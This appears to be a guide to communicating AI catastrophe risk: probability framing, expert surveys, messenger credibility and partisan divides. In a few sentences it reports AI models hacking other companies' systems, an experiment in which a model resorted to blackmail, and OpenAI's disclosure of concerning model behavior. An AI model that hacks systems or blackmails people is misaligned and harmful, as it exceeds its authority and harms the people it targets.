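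> In mid-2026, a panel of AI experts estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. The middle estimate was 2% if AI progress is slow until 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. The experts disagreed, and nobody can calculate the true figure.

Speakers need to say which outcome a probability refers to, because people use "doom" for different things. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists existential catastrophe, extinction and permanent disempowerment among the word's meanings. Outcomes stated as percentages are also easy to garble, so instead of "a 10% chance that 10% of people die", a speaker might say "a one-in-ten chance that AI kills more than 800 million people".

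The estimated probability is 2% in the slow scenario, where AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and 10% in the rapid one, where it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. A listener who considers the two scenarios equally likely, and ignores everything in between, should estimate 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 10%, or 6%. Quoting only the 10% would hide the assumption of rapid progress, which the listener may not share.

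A range can describe one expert's uncertainty or the disagreement between experts, and a speaker should say which. "Between 1% and 20%" could mean that every expert is unsure, or that some confidently say 1% and others confidently say 20%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that individual experts' uncertainty and disagreement between experts each accounted for roughly half of the variation in its panel's forecasts.

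Listeners may also want to compare a ten-year figure with yearly risks they know, such as the risk of dying in a car crash. If the chance of catastrophe is 10% over ten years and the risk p is the same every year, then:

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.10

p = 1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105

A 10% chance of catastrophe over ten years is about 1.05% a year if the annual risk is constant. Dividing by ten gives 1%, which is slightly too low because a catastrophe can happen in the second year only if it didn't happen in the first. The gap grows with the risk, so a 50% chance over ten years is about 6.7% a year, not 5%. At 1.05% a year, the chance over 30 years is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

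The yearly risk from AI is unlikely to be constant, since systems in year ten will probably be much more capable than those in year one. Most of the 10% might fall in the last few years, in which case "about 1% this year" would be wrong. The choice of period also affects how people react. In 1978, Paul Slovic and colleagues found that people favored seat belts more after reading the risk of a serious crash over a lifetime of driving than after reading the tiny risk of one on a single trip. Communicators should therefore quote the period the forecaster used and make clear that any conversion to another period is their own.

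### Words or numbers

Many experts prefer to state probabilities in words rather than numbers. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". One reader might take that to mean a 2% chance within five years, and another a 40% chance by next summer.

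In 1951, the CIA's office for intelligence estimates wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". A State Department official asked Sherman Kent, who ran the office, what that meant. Kent said the odds were about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The official had assumed much lower odds and was startled. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. He later proposed fixed meanings for these phrases, including about 75% for "probable" and about 93% for "almost certain".

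The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, assigns numerical ranges to probability terms. In its reports, "very likely" means a chance above 90% and "very unlikely" means one below 10%. David Budescu and colleagues showed in 2009 that even when people could look up these definitions, they read sentences from an IPCC report as meaning probabilities much closer to 50% than the scientists intended. A 2014 study in 24 countries found the same pattern, but people came closer to the intended meaning when the sentence itself included the range, as in "very unlikely (less than 10%)".

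This matters for AI because most published estimates are low. An audience that hears "AI is very unlikely to cause extinction" may imagine a higher probability than the speaker has in mind, yet feel that the matter needs no attention. The choice of words also influences what listeners conclude. Karl Teigen and Wibecke Brun reported in 1999 that people were far more willing to recommend a treatment with "some possibility" of helping than one whose benefit was "quite uncertain", although they thought the two phrases meant similar probabilities. "A small chance of catastrophe" and "probably no catastrophe" could likewise lead listeners to different conclusions. Giving the number with the words at least lets listeners judge for themselves.

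### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

In five experiments with 5,780 people, published in 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found that giving a numerical range to show uncertainty reduced people's trust in a figure and its source very little. Communicators often worry that an audience will stop trusting them if they admit doubt. Participants read figures such as the unemployment rate, with or without a statement of how uncertain the figure was. One experiment took place on the BBC News website. People noticed the uncertainty, and a vague statement that the true number might be higher or lower reduced trust more than a range did.

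Those figures came from official statistics with narrow margins. A speaker who gives a range of 1% to 20% for a catastrophe that has never happened is admitting far more uncertainty, and disagreement between experts may reduce trust more than a wide range does. In experiments published in 1999, Michael Smithson found that people preferred sources who agreed on a vague answer to sources who gave precise but conflicting ones, and considered the conflicting sources less credible. The research supports giving a range, but a speaker who reports that experts disagree should expect to lose some trust. "Sustaining public warnings: the nuclear and pandemic record" covers what happened when health officials had to give advice before they knew the facts.

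### When no model gives a number

Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of past trips, and astronomers can estimate the risk from an asteroid by calculating its orbit. Neither method works for an AI catastrophe, because there are no past cases to count and no accepted theory of how a highly capable system would behave. Policy researchers use the term "deep uncertainty" when experts don't know, or can't agree on, which model describes the problem and which probabilities to put into it.

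In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of extinction risk from AI. Without data or a theory, they wrote, a forecaster can offer only a personal judgment, and stating it as a number makes it look like a measurement. Nobody can check the forecaster's skill either, because if nothing happens, forecasts of 1% and 0.01% will both seem right even though they differ by a factor of 100.

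AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its surveys of AI researchers gives two reasons to ask for numbers even though the answers are rough. First, people have often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and even rough guesses can show that this is false. Second, governments have to guess at the dangers of a technology when they decide whether to speed it up or regulate it, and the guesses of many informed people are often better than one official's unstated guess. AI Impacts still advises readers to treat the figures as rough estimates and not act on the exact numbers.

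Communicators can also describe scenarios. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, says it is plausible that AI progress will slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically by 2030. It also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait for proof. Scenarios help officials look for measures that would be useful in all three cases. However, listeners may assume that the three scenarios are equally likely, which the report does not claim.

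A speaker can also ask how large the risk would have to be to justify a measure. Someone who can't choose between 1% and 20% may still think either is enough to require independent safety tests. The disagreement matters much more for a costly measure, such as halting development for decades, which might make sense at 20% but not at 0.01%. So a number is worth giving when the decision depends on it or the listener asks, as long as the speaker calls it a judgment. Decimal places, as in "14.4%", suggest a precision that no such estimate has.

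### The 2023 statement and the researcher surveys

The best-known expression of expert concern is a one-sentence statement published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of scientists and executives signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gave no probability, date or policy, so someone who put the risk at 1% could sign it, as could someone who put it at 50%. The signatures show that prominent experts took the danger seriously, but they can't show what share of experts agreed, because people chose whether to sign.

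AI Impacts tried to measure that share by writing to everyone it could reach who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the largest survey with published results, from October 2023. AI Impacts contacted about 20,000 researchers, and 2,778 took part. It asked all of them about AI's long-run impact and, to test the effect of wording, randomly assigned each participant one of three questions about extinction.

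| Outcome asked about in 2023 | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes the same outcome | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 5% | 41% |
| Advanced AI's long-run impact is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% | 38% |

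The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely, yet its median estimate was twice as high. Different, randomly chosen people answered each question, so the most likely explanation is that naming a cause made extinction easier to imagine. This resembles Tversky and Kahneman's finding that forecasters gave a higher probability to a detailed story than to a broader event.

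Answers about timing were even more sensitive to wording. Researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to do every occupation only by 2116. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap of almost 70 years. The public's answers can vary far more. In surveys linked to a 2022 forecasting tournament, the public's median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to about 1 in 15 million when the question used odds and different examples.

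The average does not show how much the researchers disagreed. The mean for the first question was 16.2%. Kestin and Soares point out that this is more than three times the median, because a minority gave very high figures. Although 68% of the researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, almost half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

The survey has drawn criticism, including a Scientific American article titled *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part, and those who fear AI may have been more likely to reply. AI Impacts answers that the invitation didn't mention risk, that about 95% of those who started the survey finished it, and that the median was also 5% among people who had given little thought to the impact of superhuman AI. These are good reasons to doubt that activists produced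 the result, but they don't show what the other 85% think. An accurate report therefore attributes the result to "researchers who answered" rather than "AI researchers".

### The newest expert surveys

AI has changed so much since 2023 that the survey is now mainly of historical interest. More recent surveys cover different experts and outcomes, and their headline figures look hard to reconcile.

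For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to judge 24 kinds of AI risk. On average, the experts saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 from each of 18 kinds if organizations and governments carried on as before. The study, run in late 2025, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. Of the invited experts whom the researchers could track, 20% completed it.

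Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 1%, even if AI progresses rapidly. They may be just as worried as the experts in the Delphi study, because the two studies define catastrophe differently. The institute's definition requires more than 800 million deaths, while the Delphi study's requires a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or severe damage to society. The financial threshold is much easier to reach, since Americans alone reported almost $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025.

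The University of Queensland (2026) announced the Delphi result as at least a 10% chance of a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. That is accurate, but a journalist who quoted only the first outcome would turn it into a forecast of a million deaths. Combining the risks as if they were independent would also be a mistake. Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe, but these risks overlap. An AI-designed pathogen, for example, could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks".

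People outside AI research also see some risk. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* surveyed 111 national security professionals between April and July 2026, with support from the Future of Life Institute. Since 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, the respondents don't represent officials in general.

| Survey | Outcome | Answer |
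|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts | AI kills more than 10% of people by 2100 | Median 2% (slow progress) or 10% (rapid progress) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts | An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050 | Median 62% |
| Saeri and colleagues, AI experts | "Dangerous capabilities" cause a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm by 2030 | Mean 21.5% |
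| Institute for Security and Technology, security professionals | AI causes at least 10 million deaths by 2050 | 40% gave at least a 5% chance |

Estimates also depend on which experts are asked. In the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events), 3% among AI experts and 4.75% among specialists in existential risk. Because communicators can find a survey to support almost any figure, they should choose a survey based on its question and sample before looking at the results.

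Researchers' opinions on what to do may have shifted more clearly. In 2023, 35% of researchers told AI Impacts that slower progress would make them most optimistic, and 39% chose faster progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The surveys used different questions and samples, which may account for part of the apparent change.

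### Does telling people that experts agree persuade them?

Climate communicators tell people that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Consensus messages like this one are meant to change what people believe about a claim by telling them how many experts agree with it. Sander van der Linden and colleagues proposed the gateway belief model in 2015 to explain how this might work. In this model, people first raise their estimate of how many scientists agree. That makes them more likely to believe in human-caused climate change and to worry about it, and those changes increase support for action.

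There is strong evidence that consensus messages raise people's estimates of expert agreement, but the evidence is weaker for each later step, starting with belief in the claim itself. In 2022, Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues pooled 43 experiments on climate change, vaccines and genetically modified food. The messages raised perceived consensus by 0.55 standard deviations but belief in the scientific claim by only 0.12. After reading such a message, the average person would give a higher estimate of the consensus than about 71% of the control group, but would believe the claim more strongly than only about 55%.

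*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* found the same decline among 10,527 people. The message's effect was 0.47 on perceived consensus, 0.06 to 0.10 on beliefs and 0.05 on worry, and it did not directly increase support for public action. Adding that 88% of climate experts call the situation a crisis made no difference. The message changed perceived consensus more among people on the right and those with less trust in climate scientists, so it didn't polarize. Most participants had degrees and lived in cities, so the figures may not hold for whole populations.

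Critics doubt that the later steps follow from the first. Dan Kahan reanalyzed the data behind the 2015 article and argued that the message had changed people's estimates of the consensus but not meaningfully changed their support for policy. The message may also work by improving people's view of scientists. In *Learning from and about scientists* (2024), an experiment with 2,545 Americans, hearing about the consensus made climate scientists seem more credible, especially more skilled, and this accounted for up to about 40% of the effect on belief. Hearing that AI experts' estimates differ by a factor of ten or more might therefore make those experts seem less skilled.

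The closest test of consensus messaging about AI concerns the technology's benefits. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which consensus messages indirectly increased support for AI research and willingness to raise awareness of it. The messages increased perceived agreement, which was linked to more favorable beliefs and more hope. The indirect effect through hope was stronger among people who thought scientists work together effectively. The results suggest that people care what AI experts agree on, but they are weak evidence of how people would respond to a warning of catastrophe, because these messages raised support for AI research through hope.

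### Reporting agreement and disagreement together

The climate message works because nearly all the experts agree on a factual claim, and the message corrects people's underestimate of that agreement. Participants in the 27-country study underestimated it by 12 percentage points on average. AI experts have no comparable agreement about how likely a catastrophe is. Their agreement is mostly that the risk deserves attention, which is partly a judgment about priorities. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 70% of respondents said society should prioritize safety research more than it did.

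*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* surveyed 111 AI experts, only 10% of those invited. Of these, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least 20% must have agreed with both statements, which are consistent because a risk can be exaggerated and still be worth working on. If a campaigner quoted the 77% as proof that experts expect a catastrophe, an opponent could answer with the 43% from the same survey.

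A consensus message about the size of the risk could also reassure people. Many members of the public already think the risk is higher than the typical expert does, which probably explains why AI Impacts' expert-opinion argument lowered estimates. Leaving out the numbers would avoid this, but it could mislead listeners who assume that concerned experts think catastrophe is likely.

An accurate sentence can report both the agreement and the disagreement:

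Most AI researchers who answered a large survey in 2023 wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, but they disagreed about how likely AI is to cause human extinction or leave humanity permanently powerless. About half put the chance at 5% or less, and almost half put it at 10% or more.

Saying "who answered" accounts for the low response rate, and giving the year lets listeners know that the researchers had not seen today's systems. Both sides of the disagreement come from the survey's most general question, which set no time limit. A speaker with more time can add the 2026 panel's figures, which refer to a clearer outcome and date. For a headline, "Most AI researchers surveyed want more safety research, but they disagree about how likely disaster is" keeps both points.

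No published experiment seems to have tested such a sentence. It will probably persuade fewer people than "experts warn of extinction", and someone who expected a 50% chance of extinction may be less worried after reading it. A communicator who wants to inform people should accept both effects, because the lower figure is closer to what most of the researchers said.

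## Choosing who delivers the warning

Listeners judge the person who gives a warning as well as the warning itself. A speaker's credibility depends mainly on expertise, honesty, and whether the speaker wants what is good for the listener. An engineer at an AI company may know exactly how its safety tests went but have good reasons to keep quiet, while a neighbor may be honest and on the listener's side but know nothing about the tests.

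### Warnings against the speaker's own interest

People usually find a speaker more believable when the message goes against the speaker's interests. In a 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams, a convicted criminal persuaded nobody when he argued for more lenient courts, but was about as persuasive as a respected official when he argued for stricter ones.

Probability theory shows why this reaction is reasonable:

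odds after the warning = odds before × (chance of the warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of the warning if it isn't)

Suppose a listener thinks a danger has a 10% chance of being real, or odds of 1 to 9. One speaker would warn of it 80% of the time if it were real and 20% of the time if it weren't. Hearing this speaker's warning raises the odds to 4 to 9, or about 31%. A second speaker, who profits from warnings, would also give one 80% of the time if the danger were real, but 60% of the time if it weren't. The same warning from this speaker raises the listener's estimate only to about 13%.

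A personal sacrifice is evidence that speakers believe what they say, but they may still be wrong.

### Three ways to hear a company leader

When the head of an AI company says the technology could kill everyone, listeners may hear an admission against the company's interests, an advertisement for a powerful product, or a request for rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Their interpretation depends on what they think the company gains by warning people.

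The calls for slower development in September 2026 supported all three readings. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that leaders of the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, even if it reduced growth. But *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. A month later, *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) argued for the advertising reading.

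A Chinese commentary, 虎嗅网's *五个男人的一台“AI末日”戏* (2026), attributes a selfish motive to everyone involved. In its account, Dario Amodei wants Anthropic to look safe before its share sale, Sam Altman needs an excuse to delay OpenAI's, and Elon Musk's company is behind and would benefit if the leaders slowed down. Among opponents of a slowdown, it notes that Jensen Huang's company Nvidia sells the chips and that President Trump had an election coming. If every statement on both sides has a selfish explanation, a listener can't tell from motives alone which side is right.

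Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, argues that the cynical readings are false. Many of these leaders gave the same warnings before they had AI companies, and experts without company ties are just as worried. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. This is good evidence that the leaders didn't invent the fear to sell a product. But they could be sincere and still benefit from the warnings, and the evidence doesn't show why they repeated them just before a share sale or whether the rules they propose would favor their own companies.

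Leaders can make their warning more likely to be read as a confession by doing something that would be foolish if they didn't believe it, such as stopping their own training while rivals continue. A leading company gives up much less by calling for everyone to slow down together. Nolan reports that both companies took steps to pause training after their models hacked other systems, but that OpenAI began training a significantly more powerful model on August 28.

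### How much people trust the possible messengers

*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) asked national samples of about 1,500 to 1,700 Americans to rate different kinds of scientists. The table shows the average ratings on a scale of 1 to 5, where higher is better.

| Rating | AI scientists (2025) | Scientists in general (2025) | Climate scientists (2023) |
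|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |

AI scientists score 0.26 points lower than scientists in general on competence, but 0.59 lower on trustworthiness and 0.52 lower on shared values. Listing a speaker's degrees and prizes therefore addresses the smallest gap. It would be more useful to explain who pays the speaker and why the speaker cares about the outcome.

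The lowest rating, for unintended consequences, means that people doubt AI scientists' caution, but also that they already accept part of the warning, since loss of control would be an unintended consequence. The survey asked about AI scientists as a group, so people may have been rating those who build the systems rather than those who warn about them.

Ratings of AI scientists differed less by politics than ratings of the other groups. Liberals rated AI scientists 0.28 points higher than conservatives did, compared with gaps of 0.85 for scientists in general and 1.32 for climate scientists. But the AI figure dates from February 2025, before AI became a subject of the 2026 election campaign.

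Pew Research Center's *Trust in Science Survey* (2026) covers a wider range of messengers. In October 2025, 77% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's interest. The share was 76% for the military, 70% for school principals, 56% for religious leaders, 47% for journalists and 36% for business leaders. When Pew asked about tech company leaders in November 2026, 33% had confidence in them, a lower share than for any other group in that survey (Ludwig, 2026, *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders*).

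Young adults are especially distrustful of AI executives. *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) reports an August 2026 poll of about 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34. Microsoft's Satya Nadella did best of the nine executives, with 35% trusting him to act responsibly on AI, and 69% did not trust OpenAI's Sam Altman. Among all adults, Gallup found that 27% trust businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025.

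None of these questions measures whether people believe a leader's warning. Neither does YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), a November 13 question about the leaders of major AI companies. Someone may distrust cigarette executives in general but still believe one who admits that smoking kills. The dial tests suggest that people don't always believe such warnings from AI executives, since conservatives found them unconvincing.

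### Changing only the messenger

Researchers who want to measure a messenger's effect have to keep the text the same and change only the name attached to it. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta came close to this in an experiment with 2,142 Americans, reported in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (2025). Participants read a positive or negative text about AI's effect on the environment, from either a scientist or a journalist, while a control group read nothing. They then rated AI's environmental effect from −100 to 100.

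The negative text lowered ratings by 28 points when it came from a scientist and by 30 when it came from a journalist. The positive text raised them by about 20 points with either messenger. The messenger clearly affected only one outcome, the preference for an AI-enabled fridge, and that could easily be chance because so many outcomes were measured. Brodeur and colleagues also cite a 2019 study of home heating choices, in which four types of messenger did equally well but the content mattered.

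The experiment suggests that communicators should spend more time on the text than on choosing between two respectable messengers. It is weaker evidence about the choices that worry people most, such as between a chief executive and a priest, because its messengers were much more alike. The journalist was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions drew on scientists' authority, and neither messenger had a product to sell. Claims about electricity use are also easier to believe than claims about human extinction, so listeners may rely more on the speaker's reputation when they hear about extinction.

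### Employees who leave and employees who stay

In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He said OpenAI's staff hadn't absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but felt they had to win the race because no rival would be as responsible.

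Coxon left Anthropic about two months before he would have received his shares, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic研究员辞职刷屏，4天7位AI大牛警告，AI或灭绝人类？* (2026). He said this meant he had no reason to talk up the company's value, which answers the advertising objection. His post had more than 100 million views within a day. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of attention to AI risk, though statements by the company leaders within days contributed to it.

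Giving up money is evidence of honesty but not of expertise, and critics attacked Coxon's expertise. In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, Bode (2026) stressed that Coxon was 27 and had worked at Anthropic for four months, and put "AI researcher" in quotation marks.

Two senior colleagues still at Anthropic supported him afterwards. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science and made the "more than 10%" estimate discussed in the previous section, added that the company doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

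Hubinger and Marks were more senior than Coxon, but their company was about to sell shares. A skeptic can dismiss Coxon as too junior and the other two as promoting their company, but then needs two separate explanations for why all three said the same thing.

Employees are the best witnesses to what happens inside a company, because outsiders can't easily find out things like whether Anthropic has a plan or what its staff say in private. Employees have less of an advantage in forecasting extinction, and Hubinger's figure is close to one that AI researchers gave in AI Impacts' surveys. A communicator should therefore quote employees mainly on what they have seen.

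The people who speak up also don't represent everyone who works on AI. 凤凰网 counted seven insiders who made worrying statements in four days, out of thousands of employees. Marks's remark that senior staff are more concerned is an impression, not a survey result. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. The letter is better evidence of how widespread the concern is, but its claim was much milder than Coxon's.

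Some insiders expressed doubt instead of certainty. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) reports that hours before Coxon's post, Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, wrote about wondering for the first time whether things were moving too fast, and not being sure. A statement like this is harder to dismiss as a sales pitch, but it gives a campaign less to quote.

Former employees can usually speak more freely than current ones. When OpenAI disclosed six new cases of "concerning or unexpected" behavior by its models, former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon discussed the risks on television (PBS News, *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns*, 2026). But former employees still need to prepare for interviews. In CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026), he said AI development "doesn't look that different" from *Terminator*,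 which invites viewers to picture the film's robot.

Audiences may also tire of resignations. 凤凰网 repeats a Silicon Valley joke that people who leave ordinary technology jobs say they are excited about their next adventure, while people who leave AI companies say they have stared into the abyss and are retiring to write poetry.

### Academics, clergy, officers and parents

Academic scientists are highly trusted and have relevant knowledge, and many own no shares in an AI company. However, few are well known. *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions* notes that Americans often can't name a living scientist. The public trusts scientists in general more than AI scientists, so it may help to introduce a speaker as "a computer scientist at the state university", as long as this is accurate and the speaker mentions any company funding.

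Clergy have little technical expertise, but the argument about AI also includes moral questions, such as whether a few companies may risk everyone's lives without asking. YouGov's *Trump's base keeps shrinking, plus polls on AI, Ebola, and more* describes a mid-2026 poll that showed Americans five statements adapted from remarks by Pope Leo XIV and by prominent AI leaders and critics. Majorities agreed with most of the statements, but respondents weren't told who had made them, so the poll can't show whether the pope's name would have helped.

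Retired officers can explain what happens when a weapon or a command system fails, so they are suitable messengers for warnings about misuse or about AI in the armed forces. But the 76% figure measures confidence in the military as a whole, and people may have less confidence in a former general who now advises a defense contractor.

A parent whose child was harmed by a chatbot can describe what happened without technical expertise, and other parents share an interest in preventing such harm. This makes these parents strong witnesses to a present harm. But their experience doesn't qualify them to say whether a future system could escape human control, and a campaign that asks them to exposes them to questions they can't answer.

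### Paid online creators

Advocacy groups have begun paying people who already have an audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week program that required about a dozen creators to devote 60% of their content to AI's effects on society. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects, and its application form mentions a budget of $100,000 a month.

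The main advantage of creators is their reach. ControlAI, a British advocacy group, got just over 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. An episode of the science show SciShow that it sponsored got 1.8 million, though view counts don't measure whether anyone changed their mind. Creators can also reach people who wouldn't look for a talk on AI safety. Janet Oganah, for example, mostly discusses AI in connection with work, and her audience is about 70% women and includes many people in East Africa and the African diaspora.

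Followers may feel that they know a creator, which makes it easier to believe that the creator is honest and shares their interests, but payment gives them reason to doubt both. Opponents already use the money as an argument. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's negative view of AI. A creator who hides a sponsor gives some support to this accusation. The section "Checking a message for honesty and dangerous detail" covers the duty to disclose funding.

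Hank Green, the best-known creator in the article, did a paid post with ControlAI but says he leans toward thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". His doubts suggest that the sponsor didn't buy his opinion, and they may make him a more believable guide to the debate. They also make him a poor advocate, because any interviewer can bring them out by asking what he thinks.

Creators depend on attention, which can distort the message. Few people watched Drew Spartz's video about the experiment in which an AI model resorted to blackmail. After he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail in Anthropic's paper, the video reached 10 million views. An organization that pays for such a video should agree on the title as well as the script with the creator.

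### Matching the messenger to the claim

The choice should start with the audience, because overall trust figures don't show the large differences between groups. A communicator can ask a few of its members whom they would believe about AI, and why. The communicator can then write down the claim and look for someone who would know whether it is true.

| Claim | Suitable messenger | Hard question to prepare for |
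|---|---|---|
| People who build AI fear what they are building | A current or former employee | Why did you take the job? |
| An AI system broke into another company | An independent investigator | Who paid you, and what couldn't you see? |
| AI could help someone make a biological weapon | A biosecurity specialist or retired officer | Couldn't they do it without AI? |
| Nobody should risk other people's lives without their consent | A member of the clergy | What do you know about computers? |
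| A chatbot encouraged my child's despair | A parent | What does this have to do with extinction? |

The communicator should then list what each possible speaker could gain if people believed the warning, including salary, shares, donations, votes and followers. Almost everyone gains something, so a conflict of interest needn't rule a person out. A conflict matters most when the audience has to take the speaker's word for the claim, and less when anyone can check it in a published report.

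Candidate speakers should rehearse with someone who disagrees with them. "How do you know?" and "What would change your mind?" are good questions to start with. If a popular speaker can't answer them, two people can share the job. At a church meeting, for example, the pastor could explain why the subject matters to the congregation, and a computer scientist from a nearby university could describe the risk and take questions.

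## Adapting messages to political and moral worldviews

The share of American liberals who worry that AI will end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives stayed near 45%, according to YouGov.

The rise among liberals is too large to be due to chance. The figure for conservatives is less precise than it looks. A sample of 400, for example, would have a margin of error of about 5 points, so their concern may have risen or fallen slightly. The question is also ambiguous. YouGov (2023) asked how concerned people were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". A reader commenting on *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it* objected that such wording mixes how likely the outcome is with how bad it would be. Liberals may now think extinction is more likely, or they may just feel more hostile to AI.

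The gap also depends on the question asked. The table adds results from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) and from a YouGov survey about technology in general.

| Question | Left | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, 2023 | Liberals 42% | Conservatives 45% | −3 |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, September 2026 | Liberals 61% | Conservatives 44% | +17 |
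| AI's risks are "very serious", September 2026 | Democrats 53% | Republicans 29% | +24 |
| Concerned about any technology ending humanity | Democrats 46% | Republicans 37% | +9 |

Not every survey shows a political divide. Clearer Thinking found that political alignment had no significant effect on people's overall concern about AI, though that measure averaged 16 concerns and could hide a split on one of them.

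### How climate change became partisan

In the late 1990s, about half of Democrats and half of Republicans told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats said so, compared with about four in ten Republicans. The gap opened mostly because Democrats became more convinced, and the gap on AI has opened the same way so far.

Climate researchers offer three main explanations, and each has a parallel in AI. One is that people take cues from party leaders. Few voters have time to study a complex subject, so they look to the positions of politicians they trust. *Understanding Public Opinion in Debates over Biomedical Research* notes that educated people are better at recognizing these cues, so college graduates in the two parties often disagree more than less educated voters do. People can also turn against a position because the other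 party supports it. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula found that Republicans' doubts about climate change tended to grow after the news covered Democratic politicians' statements on it.

Leaders are now sending such cues about AI. In September 2026, Trump blamed the warnings on "negative forces" but accepted that AI needed some regulation, according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). By contrast, 21 possible Democratic presidential candidates nearly quadrupled their mentions of technology on X between January and mid-October, according to Mills and Curi's *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (2026). The candidates' press releases about technology dealt most often with data centers and phone bans in schools, so the growing attention may have little to do with extinction.

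Even word choice can signal a political side. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), whose headline refers to "The Era of Super Intelligence", announced an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence". Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence. Speakers can avoid the word "superintelligence", which one side uses for an achievement and the other for a threat, by saying "AI systems more capable than any human" instead.

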